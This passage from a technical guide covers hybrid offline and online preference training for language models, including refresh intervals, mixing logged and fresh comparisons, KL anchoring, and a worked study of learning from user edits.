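The cold-start selectors hardly improved on always choosing the same model, and the warm-started selector beat the best of them by 1.3 points. Bao and colleagues kept the selector frozen during the test, so this gain doesn't show the value of learning from live traffic. The selector was also unstable, sending 16.7% of paraphrased requests to a different model from the one it chose for the original request. Breaking near-ties in favour of the model with the better average reward cut that to 2.4%, but lowered the score by about 0.9.

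A selector would suit the file-recovery assistant if the developer already had a frozen version for each style. Comparing three versions takes few ratings, and the rating can be anything users supply, including how much they edit the answer. But a selector can't give an answer that none of its models would give.

A developer can also freeze the policy and update only the reward model. The policy writes several candidates, and the reward model picks the one to send. In the file-recovery example, only 18% of sets of 20 candidates include style C, so even a perfect reward model can't raise C's share of sent responses above 18%.

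Updating all the weights removes that ceiling, but it can also damage skills unrelated to the feedback, so the other four settings need more care than they do with a selector.

### When to switch

It may be time to switch to online updates when another pass over the log no longer improves the policy. In a summarization experiment by Kim and colleagues, DPO on a fixed batch of responses stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. On general chat, one round of on-policy DPO gave a length-corrected win rate of 39.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes over a fixed set reached 41.3%, and three rounds with fresh responses reached 45.4%.

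A flat validation score is a weaker sign because it depends on what the developer measures. Accuracy on held-out logged pairs is a poor measure, since Tang and colleagues found that it had little relation to win rate. The win rate of newly generated responses is a better one. A plateau can also come from the loss function rather than the logged data.

I would give most weight to where the remaining uncertainty lies.

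In the file-recovery log of 1,000 answers, style C accounts for 93% of the total variance in the three estimated approval rates. That share would be the same after 100 answers or 100,000, because the reference policy always gives C 1% of the time. The developer therefore can't choose when to switch to online updates from a high share alone, and should also check that the log has settled the comparisons between the styles it covers well. B leads A by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.040, so that comparison is fairly secure and more logging would mostly repeat it.

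Zhao, Wang and colleagues point out that outside examples can teach a model behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, whereas on-policy training improves what it does on its own. If the policy almost never gives C, the developer should therefore add written examples of C to the offline stage, before switching to online updates.

How much the offline stage helps is itself uncertain, since it improved the final result for only one of Swamy and colleagues' two models.

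### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues call training semi-online when the copy of the model that generates responses is refreshed every $s$ updates, where $s$ is finite and greater than 1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using an answer checker for maths and a reward model for chat.

| Refresh interval | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
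| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 updates | – | 58.5% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |

On maths, refreshing the response-generating model every 100 updates was enough, since the differences among the refreshed runs are within the noise. It was not enough on chat, where the runs used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates meant about three passes over the prompts with responses from the same outdated model. Comparing the refreshed maths runs with the offline run is also complicated, because the refreshed runs updated DPO's reference policy and the offline run did not.

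Refreshing less often saves time because generation and training can run in parallel. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, used some processors to generate responses while others trained the model on responses from one update earlier. This matched the quality of ordinary online training and ran about 25% faster for a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and 68% faster on school maths.

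They also tested longer delays by taking up to 64 updates on responses from one old policy. PPO did almost as well with two updates as with one, but got steadily worse with more. Online DPO tolerated delay best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at 64 updates. Larger policies tolerated delay better, but larger reward models didn't help.

Results from other asynchronous systems differ. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that stale data had a negligible effect once the training corrected for it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a maximum lag of eight worked best. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that a larger maximum lag slowed early progress. It also distinguishes lag that builds up while a response is being written from lag that builds up while the response waits for training. Human labelling mainly adds to the waiting time. Labels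 from a live product can take hours. For example, the update cycle at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, takes five hours.

The right lag limit depends on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets how far the policy moves in each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They varied both $\eta$ and the refresh interval $S$. In the main experiment, every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ stayed stable, and every run at or above $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

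The threshold doesn't carry over to other methods. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs with DPO were stable at $S\eta = 10^{-5}$, well above that threshold, and unstable at $10^{-4}$. A developer has to find the stability boundary with a few short runs on their own model.

Correcting for staleness has a cost of its own. The usual correction weights each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A few responses can then dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

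$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 63 responses in a batch have weight 1 and one has weight 50, the effective sample size is about five, meaning the batch carries about as much information as five equally weighted responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisy updates. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and training remained stable with data up to 128 steps old.

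### How to mix old and new data

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, give the most explicit rule for combining a log with online comparisons. Their method, HPO (not to be confused with Song and colleagues' HyPO), runs as follows:

1. Start with the reference policy, a log of labelled pairs and an empty online set. Choose a number $\gamma$ of logged pairs per step and an optimism weight $\alpha$.
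2. At step $t$, take a new prompt. The current policy writes one response, and a second policy, the sampler, writes the other.
3. A person picks the better response. The pair joins the online set, which now holds $t$ pairs.
4. Draw $\gamma$ pairs at random from the log and combine them with the whole online set.
5. Draw $t + \gamma$ unlabelled responses from the sampler. These form the optimism set.
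6. Choose the next policy to minimise

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{optimism set}} \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{combined pairs}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

7. Rebuild the sampler from the policies so far, for example as their average, and return to step 2. After $T$ steps, output the best policy found.

The first sum is XPO's optimism term, applied to the sampler's responses, and the second is the DPO loss on old and new pairs together. With $\gamma = 0$, the method reduces to XPO and does not use the log. Otherwise, the log's share of the labelled pairs is $\gamma/(t+\gamma)$, which shrinks as $t$ grows, without further tuning. For $\gamma = 500$, it is 50% at step 500 and 20% at step 2,000.

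Leaving out logarithms of $T$, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\Big(1 + \frac{\gamma}{T}\Big)\frac{S_\gamma \log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

$S_\gamma$ measures how often the learner meets responses whose value is still unclear from its earlier data. Raising $\gamma$ lowers $S_\gamma$ but raises the factor $1 + \gamma/T$. At $\gamma = T$ that factor is 2, so the logged data improves the bound only if it cuts $S_\gamma$ by more than half.

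The benefit is easiest to see when rewards are linear in $d$ features. Bose and colleagues prove that in the worst case, neither purely offline nor purely online learning can get closer to the optimum than about $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ with $n$ labels. HPO's bound with $T$ online labels grows like $\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions in feature space that the log barely covers. If the log covers 90 of 100 directions, the same guarantee takes a tenth as many online labels. The log doesn't have to contain the best response, only responses that share its features.

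Bose and colleagues' claim that this beats the lower bounds holds only for the dependence on $d$. The HPO bound also contains the factor $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is 7.4 at $R_{\max} = 1$. With all other constants set to 1, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ would have to be below $d/55$ for the bound to fall under $\sqrt{d^2/T}$. $T$ also counts only online labels, and identifying the best policy in the last step would take labels that the bound leaves out.

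Bose and colleagues tested HPO in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features, not on a language model. The log held 500 pairs from the reference policy, too few for offline methods to find a good policy. They also set $\gamma$ to 500. HPO's regret grew much more slowly than the online methods' regret, and its policy was closer to the optimum for the same total number of labels. This supports using a poor log as a starting point, but they report only one value of $\gamma$, so the experiment doesn't show which value is best.

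An online system can also discard old pairs. On-policy DPO, as Kim and colleagues analyse it, trains each round on only the newest batch. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, warn that on-policy algorithms don't naturally cope with stores of old responses, so they use a loss designed for off-policy data. The usefulness of old pairs depends largely on which model learns from them. A reward model can keep using them, because a person's choice between two answers stays valid whichever policy produced them. A policy may gain little from a pair once it no longer generates either answer, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that heavy shuffling hurt.

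### Which policy to anchor to

The KL penalty can measure distance from the original reference, from the previous round's policy, or from a moving average of recent policies. With the original reference, repeated rounds aim at the same optimum. With the previous policy, each round tilts the probabilities again, and after $K$ perfectly solved rounds the result is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

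which is the optimum for a KL weight of $\beta/K$. The table shows the file-recovery example at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Rounds anchored to the previous policy | A | B | C | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 0.69 |

Kim and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring response instead of matching the target distribution. For these users that would be an improvement, but moving the anchor is safe only to the extent that the reward model is accurate. If the reward model scored C at 0.7 when its true approval rate was 0.4, five rounds anchored to the previous policy would lower average approval to 0.42, compared with 0.53 under the original anchor.

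Experiments give mixed evidence on whether to move the reference policy during training. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward and anchors it to the previous policy. Its AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted part of the reward already learned kept improving, reaching 44.1%. These gaps are small, and the table gives no margin of error. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, moving the reference along with the generator helped, while keeping it fixed made answers more likely to shrink until performance fell. The difference may arise because an answer checker is much harder to exploit than a chat reward model.

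Asghari and colleagues used a moving average, which falls between the two. They did not test it separately from their other changes, so its contribution is unknown.

### Why on-policy rounds improve their own coverage

The January 2026 analysis by Kim and colleagues explains how plain on-policy DPO can overcome poor coverage without an exploration bonus. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after round $k$. Leaving out constants, a round with $n$ comparisons gives

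$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. A policy closer to the target gives responses more like the target's, so $C$ falls as $r$ falls. Each round therefore produces better data for the next one.

The table shows this recursion under the paper's worst-case formula, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, starting from a coefficient of 100. The batch is just large enough to halve the error in the first round.

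| Round | Coverage coefficient at the start | Error, on-policy | Error, all batches from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

Matching the error reached after the fourth on-policy round would take about 72 batches sampled from the reference policy. If each batch were a quarter of the size, the error would stay at its starting value of 2.3 in every round. The guarantee holds only if the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to the initial coverage coefficient.

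The proof's constants make that threshold useless for planning, because it is far higher than real runs need. For three features, a reward scale of 1, a coefficient of 100 and a 1% risk of failure, the threshold for halving the error each round is nearly 300 million comparisons per round.

The batch size needed to halve an error of $r$ is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. From a starting error of 2.3, four successive halvings need batches in the proportions 19, 7.5, 9.5 and 21. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and late ones because the remaining error is small.

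### A schedule for 50,000 labels

The following schedule is an untested example. It assumes paid annotators, a log that covers the best responses about as poorly as the file-recovery log does, and a budget of 50,000 comparisons. It sets aside 3,000 for testing and divides the other 47,000 roughly in the proportions above.

| Stage | New labels | Who writes the responses | Logged pairs mixed in | Log's share of the training pairs |
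|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 15,000 | Reference policy | 15,000 | 100% |
| Round 1 | 6,000 | Policy from the offline stage | 6,000 | 50% |
| Round 2 | 8,000 | Policy from round 1 | 6,000 | 30% |
| Round 3 | 18,000 | Policy from round 2 | 6,000 | 16% |
| Tests | 3,000 | New and previous policies | – | – |

The offline stage uses 30% of the budget. Each online round keeps all earlier online pairs and adds 6,000 from the log, as HPO would with $\gamma = 6{,}000$, so the log's share falls as online pairs accumulate. The reward model trains on this mix, then scores the policy's new responses. The policy trains on those scored responses, with the original reference as the anchor. The policy generates fresh responses every ten updates, so it doesn't train on stale ones while annotators work.

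After each online round, annotators compare the new policy with the previous one on 1,000 prompts, and the developer keeps the new policy if it wins at least 526 times. The new policy would pass about 5% of the time if the two were equally good, and about 94% of the time if its true win rate were 55%. If it fails, the developer restores the previous policy, keeps the labels, halves the learning rate and trains again. The labels for the repeat test are taken from round 3. The developer should also restore the previous policy if the new one does clearly worse on a fixed set of maths and coding questions, even if annotators prefer its answers.

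A developer who already has a large labelled log can skip collecting the first 15,000 labels and collect that many more in the online rounds instead. If the log came from different users, the bias limits discussed earlier apply, and a smaller $\gamma$ is safer.

### Signs of a bad setting

Training can collapse after a long period of improvement. In Song, Xu and colleagues' unstable runs, reward often rose before it dropped abruptly. The number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, training collapsed after 160 updates at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$, but was still stable after about 1,400 at $8 \times 10^{-8}$. A developer who lowers the rate should therefore train well past the point where a delayed collapse would be expected. Successive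 gradients became more similar before some collapses, but too late to give much warning. Asghari and colleagues' affirmative nudge prevented a similar collapse in their own system.

Forgetting shows up only on tasks that the feedback doesn't cover. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on maths, which raised its MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 58.7%, and then on chat. The chat training raised its AlpacaEval win rate to 78.8%, but its MATH500 accuracy fell to 33.3%, lower than before the maths training. Training on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. Mixing prompts from the old task into every online batch is therefore a better default than training on one task after the other.

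Loss of variety is harder to repair. In the same maths experiments, the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across its options, fell sharply in every refreshed run. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss didn't reliably keep it stable. In a schedule that depends on fresh comparisons, loss of variety also wastes labels, because a choice between two nearly identical answers provides little information. Answer length can also drift. Some maths runs collapsed into very short answers, while chat answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

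## A worked case: learning from user edits

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) built a small hybrid schedule that uses users' edits to a model's responses. They trained several policies on a log of edits, then used live edits to choose among them. They also proved guarantees for the training methods, so their results can be used to check the theory.

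### The protocol

The tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An assistant summarises documents, or writes emails from notes, for a simulated user whose hidden preferences depend on the type of document. For example, the user wants a Wikipedia page summarised in brief bullet points and a news article summarised as a playful story for young children. The assistant sees the document but not its type. GPT-4 plays the user and edits any response that it judges not to meet the preferences. The score is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that the user must insert, delete or replace, summed over 200 rounds. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) had already scored a learner by how much effort an expert spends correcting it.

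Gao and colleagues changed the prompt and left the model frozen. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edit. When a similar document arrives, the assistant's prompt includes that description. Compared with no learning, this method reduced editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. Two simpler methods that learned one description for all documents increased editing on summaries, by 20% and 35%.

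Misra and colleagues added an offline stage and trained the model itself:

1. The developer starts with a log of $n$ triples $(x_i, y_i, y_i')$. Each holds a prompt, a response from the reference policy, and the user's edited version. If the user changed nothing, $y_i' = y_i$.
2. The developer trains on the log.
3. In each of $T$ online rounds, a prompt arrives, the assistant responds with $y_t$, and the user edits it to $y_t'$. The round's cost is the edit distance $c_t$ between the two.
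4. The total score is $c_1 + \dots + c_T$, and lower is better.

Edit cost replaces negative reward in the definitions of the penalised optimum $\pi^*$ and of regret. The online users may differ from the users who produced the log.

### Three kinds of feedback in one edit

Suppose the file-recovery assistant gives a terse answer and the user rewrites it as numbered steps with a warning. The developer can use this edit in three ways.

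The first way to use an edit is to treat the edited version as a target text. Supervised training raises the average of $\log \pi(y_i' \mid x_i)$, so the policy learns to imitate the edited versions. This method doesn't use the originals.

The second way to use an edit is as a preference. DPO can train on the pair, with the edited version preferred to the original. An unedited response contributes nothing to DPO training, because the two texts are identical and the loss is constant. Supervised training does imitate unedited responses, which helps if users left them alone because they were good but hurts if users didn't bother to fix them.

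The third way to use an edit is as a cost. The developer fits a model that predicts how much editing a response will need, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with low predicted cost. The version that Misra and colleagues analyse is pessimistic, meaning that it assumes the highest cost that is plausible given the logged data. Nobody can compute that highest cost for a large language model, and Misra and colleagues did not run this method.

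### Comparing the offline guarantees

The guarantees for supervised training and DPO need a model of how users edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$. Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about it:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}, \qquad q(y^* \mid x,y) \ge \gamma_{\min}$$

Under the first assumption, called the balance equation, if the optimum gives guided answers ten times as often as terse ones, users must be ten times as likely to turn a terse answer into a guided one as the reverse. This implies that the logged pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, with lower cost in place of higher reward, which justifies DPO even though the user wrote one of the two responses. Under the second assumption, users produce the optimum's most probable response $y^*$ at least a fraction $\gamma_{\min}$ of the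 time, whatever response they start from.

The table shows, up to constants, how many edits each method needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Here $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and cost functions.

| Method | Edits needed | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / \varepsilon^2$ | Up to about $(1-\gamma_{\min})\,D$ |
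| DPO | $C_{\text{pref}}^2 \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / (s^2\varepsilon^2)$ | None |
| Cost model | $\big(\log\lvert\Pi\rvert + C\,d\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert\big)/\varepsilon^2$ | None |

$D$ is the total variation distance between the reference policy and the optimal policy, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. $C_{\text{pref}}$ measures how well the logged pairs cover the comparisons that matter. $s$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, which makes the DPO bound exponential in the range of rewards. $C$ is the average coverage coefficient of the optimal policy, and $d$ is the eluder dimension.

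The coverage coefficient does not apply to supervised training because users write the missing responses themselves. In the file-recovery log, a policy that always gives style C has a coverage coefficient of 100, so the cost method needs correspondingly more data. If users rewrote half of all the answers into style C, the edited log would contain 505 style C answers instead of 10.

Misra and colleagues conclude from the bounds that supervised training is best when its remaining error is below the target, and that DPO is best when the pairs have good coverage. When neither condition holds, the cost method is best if the cost function is simple and the log covers the optimum. This guidance is reasonable, but it rests on comparing upper bounds.

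### Why more edits don't remove the error

Suppose the log has 80% of answers in style A, 19% in B and 1% in C, and $\beta$ is so small that the optimal policy always uses C. If users rewrite half of all answers into style C, the edited log has 40% A, 9.5% B and 50.5% C. A policy that imitates it perfectly uses the wrong style 49.5% of the time. Ten million more edits of the same kind would only let the developer measure those proportions more accurately.

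The proof separates these two errors. Write $q \circ \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the distribution of edited reference responses. Then, leaving out constants,

$$\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\hat\pi - q \circ \pi_{\text{ref}}\|}_{\text{at most about } \sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|q \circ \pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi^*\|}_{\text{at most } (1-\gamma_{\min})D}$$

Only the first term depends on $n$. To shrink the second, the developer needs either users who edit more thoroughly or a better policy to generate the responses they edit.

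### Training again on fresh edits

An online learner can supply that better policy. The contraction property, which Misra and colleagues derive from their assumptions, holds for any policy $\pi$:

$$\|q \circ \pi - \pi^*\| \;\le\; (1-\gamma_{\min})\,\|\pi - \pi^*\|$$

One round of editing brings the responses closer to the optimum by at least a fixed proportion. Editing leaves the optimal policy $\pi^*$ unchanged, because summing the balance equation over all starting responses shows that edits in each direction cancel out. Users also turn at least a fraction $\gamma_{\min}$ of any policy's responses into $y^*$, so the edited versions of $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ can differ only on the rest.

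Epoch supervised learning repeats this process:

1. Start with the reference policy.
2. Keep the policy fixed for one epoch while users edit its responses.
3. Train a new policy to imitate that epoch's edited versions, without the older data.
4. Start a longer epoch with the new policy.

With $\gamma_{\min} = 0.5$, each epoch halves the distance to the optimum, apart from sampling error. Sampling error must also halve in each epoch, which takes four times as many edits as in the previous one. The table applies the epoch-length formula to the file-recovery example, with 1,000 candidate policies and a 1% risk of failure.

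| Epoch | Responses in the epoch | Distance at the start, no sampling error | Distance at the start, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 435 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,844 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 7,669 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 31,590 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Sampling error delays the guaranteed improvement by about two epochs. After that, each epoch has about four times as many rounds as the last, with roughly half the loss per round, so regret roughly doubles while the number of rounds quadruples. Total regret therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms:

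$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{c_{\max} + V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_{\min})^2}\;L^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\log\frac{T|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible edit cost, $V_{\max}$ limits how far the candidate policies depart from the reference, and $L$ is the number of epochs, which grows like $\log T$. Misra and colleagues present this algorithm as theory and did not test it.

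### How realistic the user model is

For free text, $\gamma_{\min}$ has to be very small. Editing leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so that policy must produce $y^*$ with probability at least $\gamma_{\min}$. If a thousand wordings of the guided answer are equally good, each has a probability of at most 0.001, so $\gamma_{\min}$ can be no larger than that. At 0.001, the guaranteed halving of the distance takes about 690 epochs, and the constant in the regret bound is some 4,600 times larger than at $\gamma_{\min} = 0.5$. Actual progress could be much faster, because the bound counts only edits that arrive at one particular text. If users rewrote half of all answers, choosing among the thousand wordings at random, the distance would still halve in every epoch.

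The balance equation is also hard to satisfy. At any positive $\beta$, the optimal policy sometimes gives terse answers, so the equation requires users who turn terse answers into guided ones to occasionally do the reverse, which real users have little reason to do.

If users improve an answer by only one step, from A to B or from B to C, they never turn A into C, so $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0 and the contraction property does not guarantee any progress. Yet after supervised training on their first edits, the model would answer B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, and after a second epoch it would answer only C.

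An older theory handles such users better. In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced for search engines and recommendations, the user's version only has to close a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the best response:

$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[r(x,y^*) - r(x,y)\big]$$

For the one-step users, $\alpha$ is 0.5, since moving from A to B gains 0.10 of a possible 0.20. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that a simple algorithm has total regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ when the reward is linear in known features. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Less thorough edits slow learning but leave no permanent error, because the algorithm treats each edit as a preference, not as a text to imitate. Edits that make a response worse add a separate term to the regret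 bound.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues had already extended this regret bound to general preference learners in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024), although Misra and colleagues say they know of no earlier theory on edits. Tucker and colleagues also tested online DPO on improved responses, with a trained model simulating the user. On summaries, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved even when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens. In another test, the simulated user supplied a response only slightly better than the policy's own. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a policy trained on choices between two of its own responses. Tucker and colleagues attribute the advantage to the user's guidance of exploration, whereas a policy that writes both responses has to find better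 ones by chance.

### Choosing among policies online

The hybrid that Misra and colleagues tested does much less online than epoch supervised learning. Two hundred rounds are too few to retrain a large model, so they trained several policies offline and froze them. An upper-confidence-bound rule then picked which one should answer. At round $t$, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - a\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

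where $N(\pi)$ is the number of times it has used policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost so far. They set the constant $a$ to 150, roughly the starting model's average edit cost, and did not tune it.

Suppose that at round 100 the rule has used three policies 70, 20 and 9 times, with average costs of 40, 90 and 100. Their scores are 1.5, 18.0 and −7.3, so the rule tries the third policy again because it has the lowest score. That policy has the highest average cost, but nine trials are too few to rule it out.

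This rule resembles the selector of Bao and colleagues, except that it ignores the prompt. If one policy wrote better bullet points and another wrote better stories, the rule could not assign each document to the right policy. It also can't be expected to beat the best policy on its list.

### The experiment

Misra and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and collected 20,000 logged edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model simulated the user. They collected each log twice, once from a strong user, who edited for every hidden preference, and once from a weak user, who each time picked only some of the preferences to edit for. The same ideal response would satisfy both users. All $T = 200$ online rounds used the strong user.

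They compared supervised training, DPO, training on the sum of the two losses, and the hybrid, which chose among the three resulting policies. The table gives the average edit distance divided by response length, over three seeds. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best method in any one setting.

| Method | Summaries, strong log | Summaries, weak log | Emails, strong log | Emails, weak log | Largest gap |
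|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.736 |
| Supervised | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.870 |
| Combined loss | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 |
| Hybrid | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.159 |

Supervised training did much worse on summaries when the log came from the weak user rather than the strong one, as the theory predicts for less thorough edits. On emails, the change was within the error. DPO beat supervised training on both weak-user logs, which is also consistent with the theory, though on summaries the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. On the strong-user logs, DPO did better on one task and supervised training on the other.

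On summaries with the strong log, DPO did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off long repetitions in every method's output before scoring. Part of DPO's poor result may therefore come from unstable training rather than a lack of information in the preferences.

### Did the hybrid help?

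The hybrid had the smallest worst-case gap, 0.159 against 0.161 for the combined loss, but the difference is far smaller than the hybrid's standard deviation of 0.04. The combined loss beat the hybrid in three of the four settings and had a lower average cost over all four, 0.35 against 0.38. DPO alone had the lowest cost in both email settings.

The evidence for robustness looks better if the gaps are recalculated from the averages in the table. The largest gap is then 0.084 for the hybrid and 0.150 for the combined loss. The published figures are probably averages of each seed's largest gap, which would make noisy methods look worse. The combined loss did badly only on emails with the weak log, where it was barely better than the starting model. Misra and colleagues suggest that their validation test, which measured how well a policy predicted held-out edits, may have led to a poor weight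 for the supervised loss.

Picking one of the three policies at random each round has an expected cost of 0.61 and 0.71 on summaries and 0.37 and 0.43 on emails, in the table's order. The hybrid did far better than random choice on summaries, where the policies differed widely, so the rule clearly learned to avoid the bad ones. On emails with the strong log, its 0.420 was worse than random choice and worse than all three policies. A rule that only selects among policies cannot do worse than all of them on average, so this result must be largely noise.

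A second test kept the trained policies but replaced the online user with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The combined loss then had the lowest cost of any method in three settings. The hybrid again had a slightly smaller worst-case gap, 0.086 against 0.096, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

For a developer, the combined loss is the better default. The selector protects against having trained with that loss badly, but it uses some of its 200 rounds on worse policies. It is most useful when the developer can't tell in advance which policy users will prefer, for example because the log came from different people. The experiment does not show whether updating the model on live edits would help, since no weights changed after the offline stage.

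### What edit cost measures

Edit cost directly measures the work a user does, but it is only a rough measure of whether the model has learned what the user wants. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined the original tasks by giving models different subsets of the true preferences. They found a correlation of only −0.43 between edit distance and how accurate the preferences were. The distance varied a lot even between responses written with identical preferences. Some hidden preferences, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway, and versions of "short" appear in four of the five summary types. They also point out that any response good enough that the user doesn't edit it gets an edit cost of zero, so the score can't separate adequate responses from excellent ones.

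Tests of these tasks with human editors have been small. Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit 20 summaries, some from their method and some from a model that knew the true preferences. Total edits averaged 211 tokens for their method and 98 for the informed model, which also did better with the simulated user.

With real users, edit cost can also fall without the responses improving. Someone who gives up on a bad answer makes no edits, so the protocol records an edit cost of zero, as it would for a perfect response. Edit cost is also a poor measure of how serious an error is, because correcting a wrong menu name in a file-recovery answer takes a word or two, while a harmless change of tone may take fifty. A developer who trains on edit cost should therefore have people grade a sample of the unedited responses and count serious errors separately.

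## Evaluating a schedule before release

Total edit cost over 200 rounds combines how much users had to edit while a schedule was learning with how good its final policy was. A developer choosing between schedules needs to see the two separately, because the schedule with the better final policy may have required more editing during learning.

### What to measure

Suppose two schedules each answer 10,000 file-recovery questions, and always answering in the best style would earn an approval rate of 0.70. The approval rates below are invented.

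| Answers | Cautious schedule | Exploring schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Approvals lost in total | 740 | 1,040 |

The exploring schedule ends with the better policy but gets 300 fewer approvals along the way. Its final policy averages 0.05 more approvals per answer, so it makes up the difference after 6,000 answers. The cautious schedule is better if the developer expects to replace the model before then.

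If paid annotators supply the feedback, the developer should plot quality against the number of labels used and look at the whole curve. When Singhal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO led online DPO on AlpacaEval by 2.9 points at the last of three checkpoints. The lead was only 0.6 points at the middle checkpoint, where online DPO had its highest score.

Developers should test the model after the whole schedule, on prompts that no stage of training used. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for one small Qwen model, the offline method that scored best before online reinforcement learning led to the worst policy after it. A developer who chooses an offline method by its score at that stage can therefore choose the wrong one.

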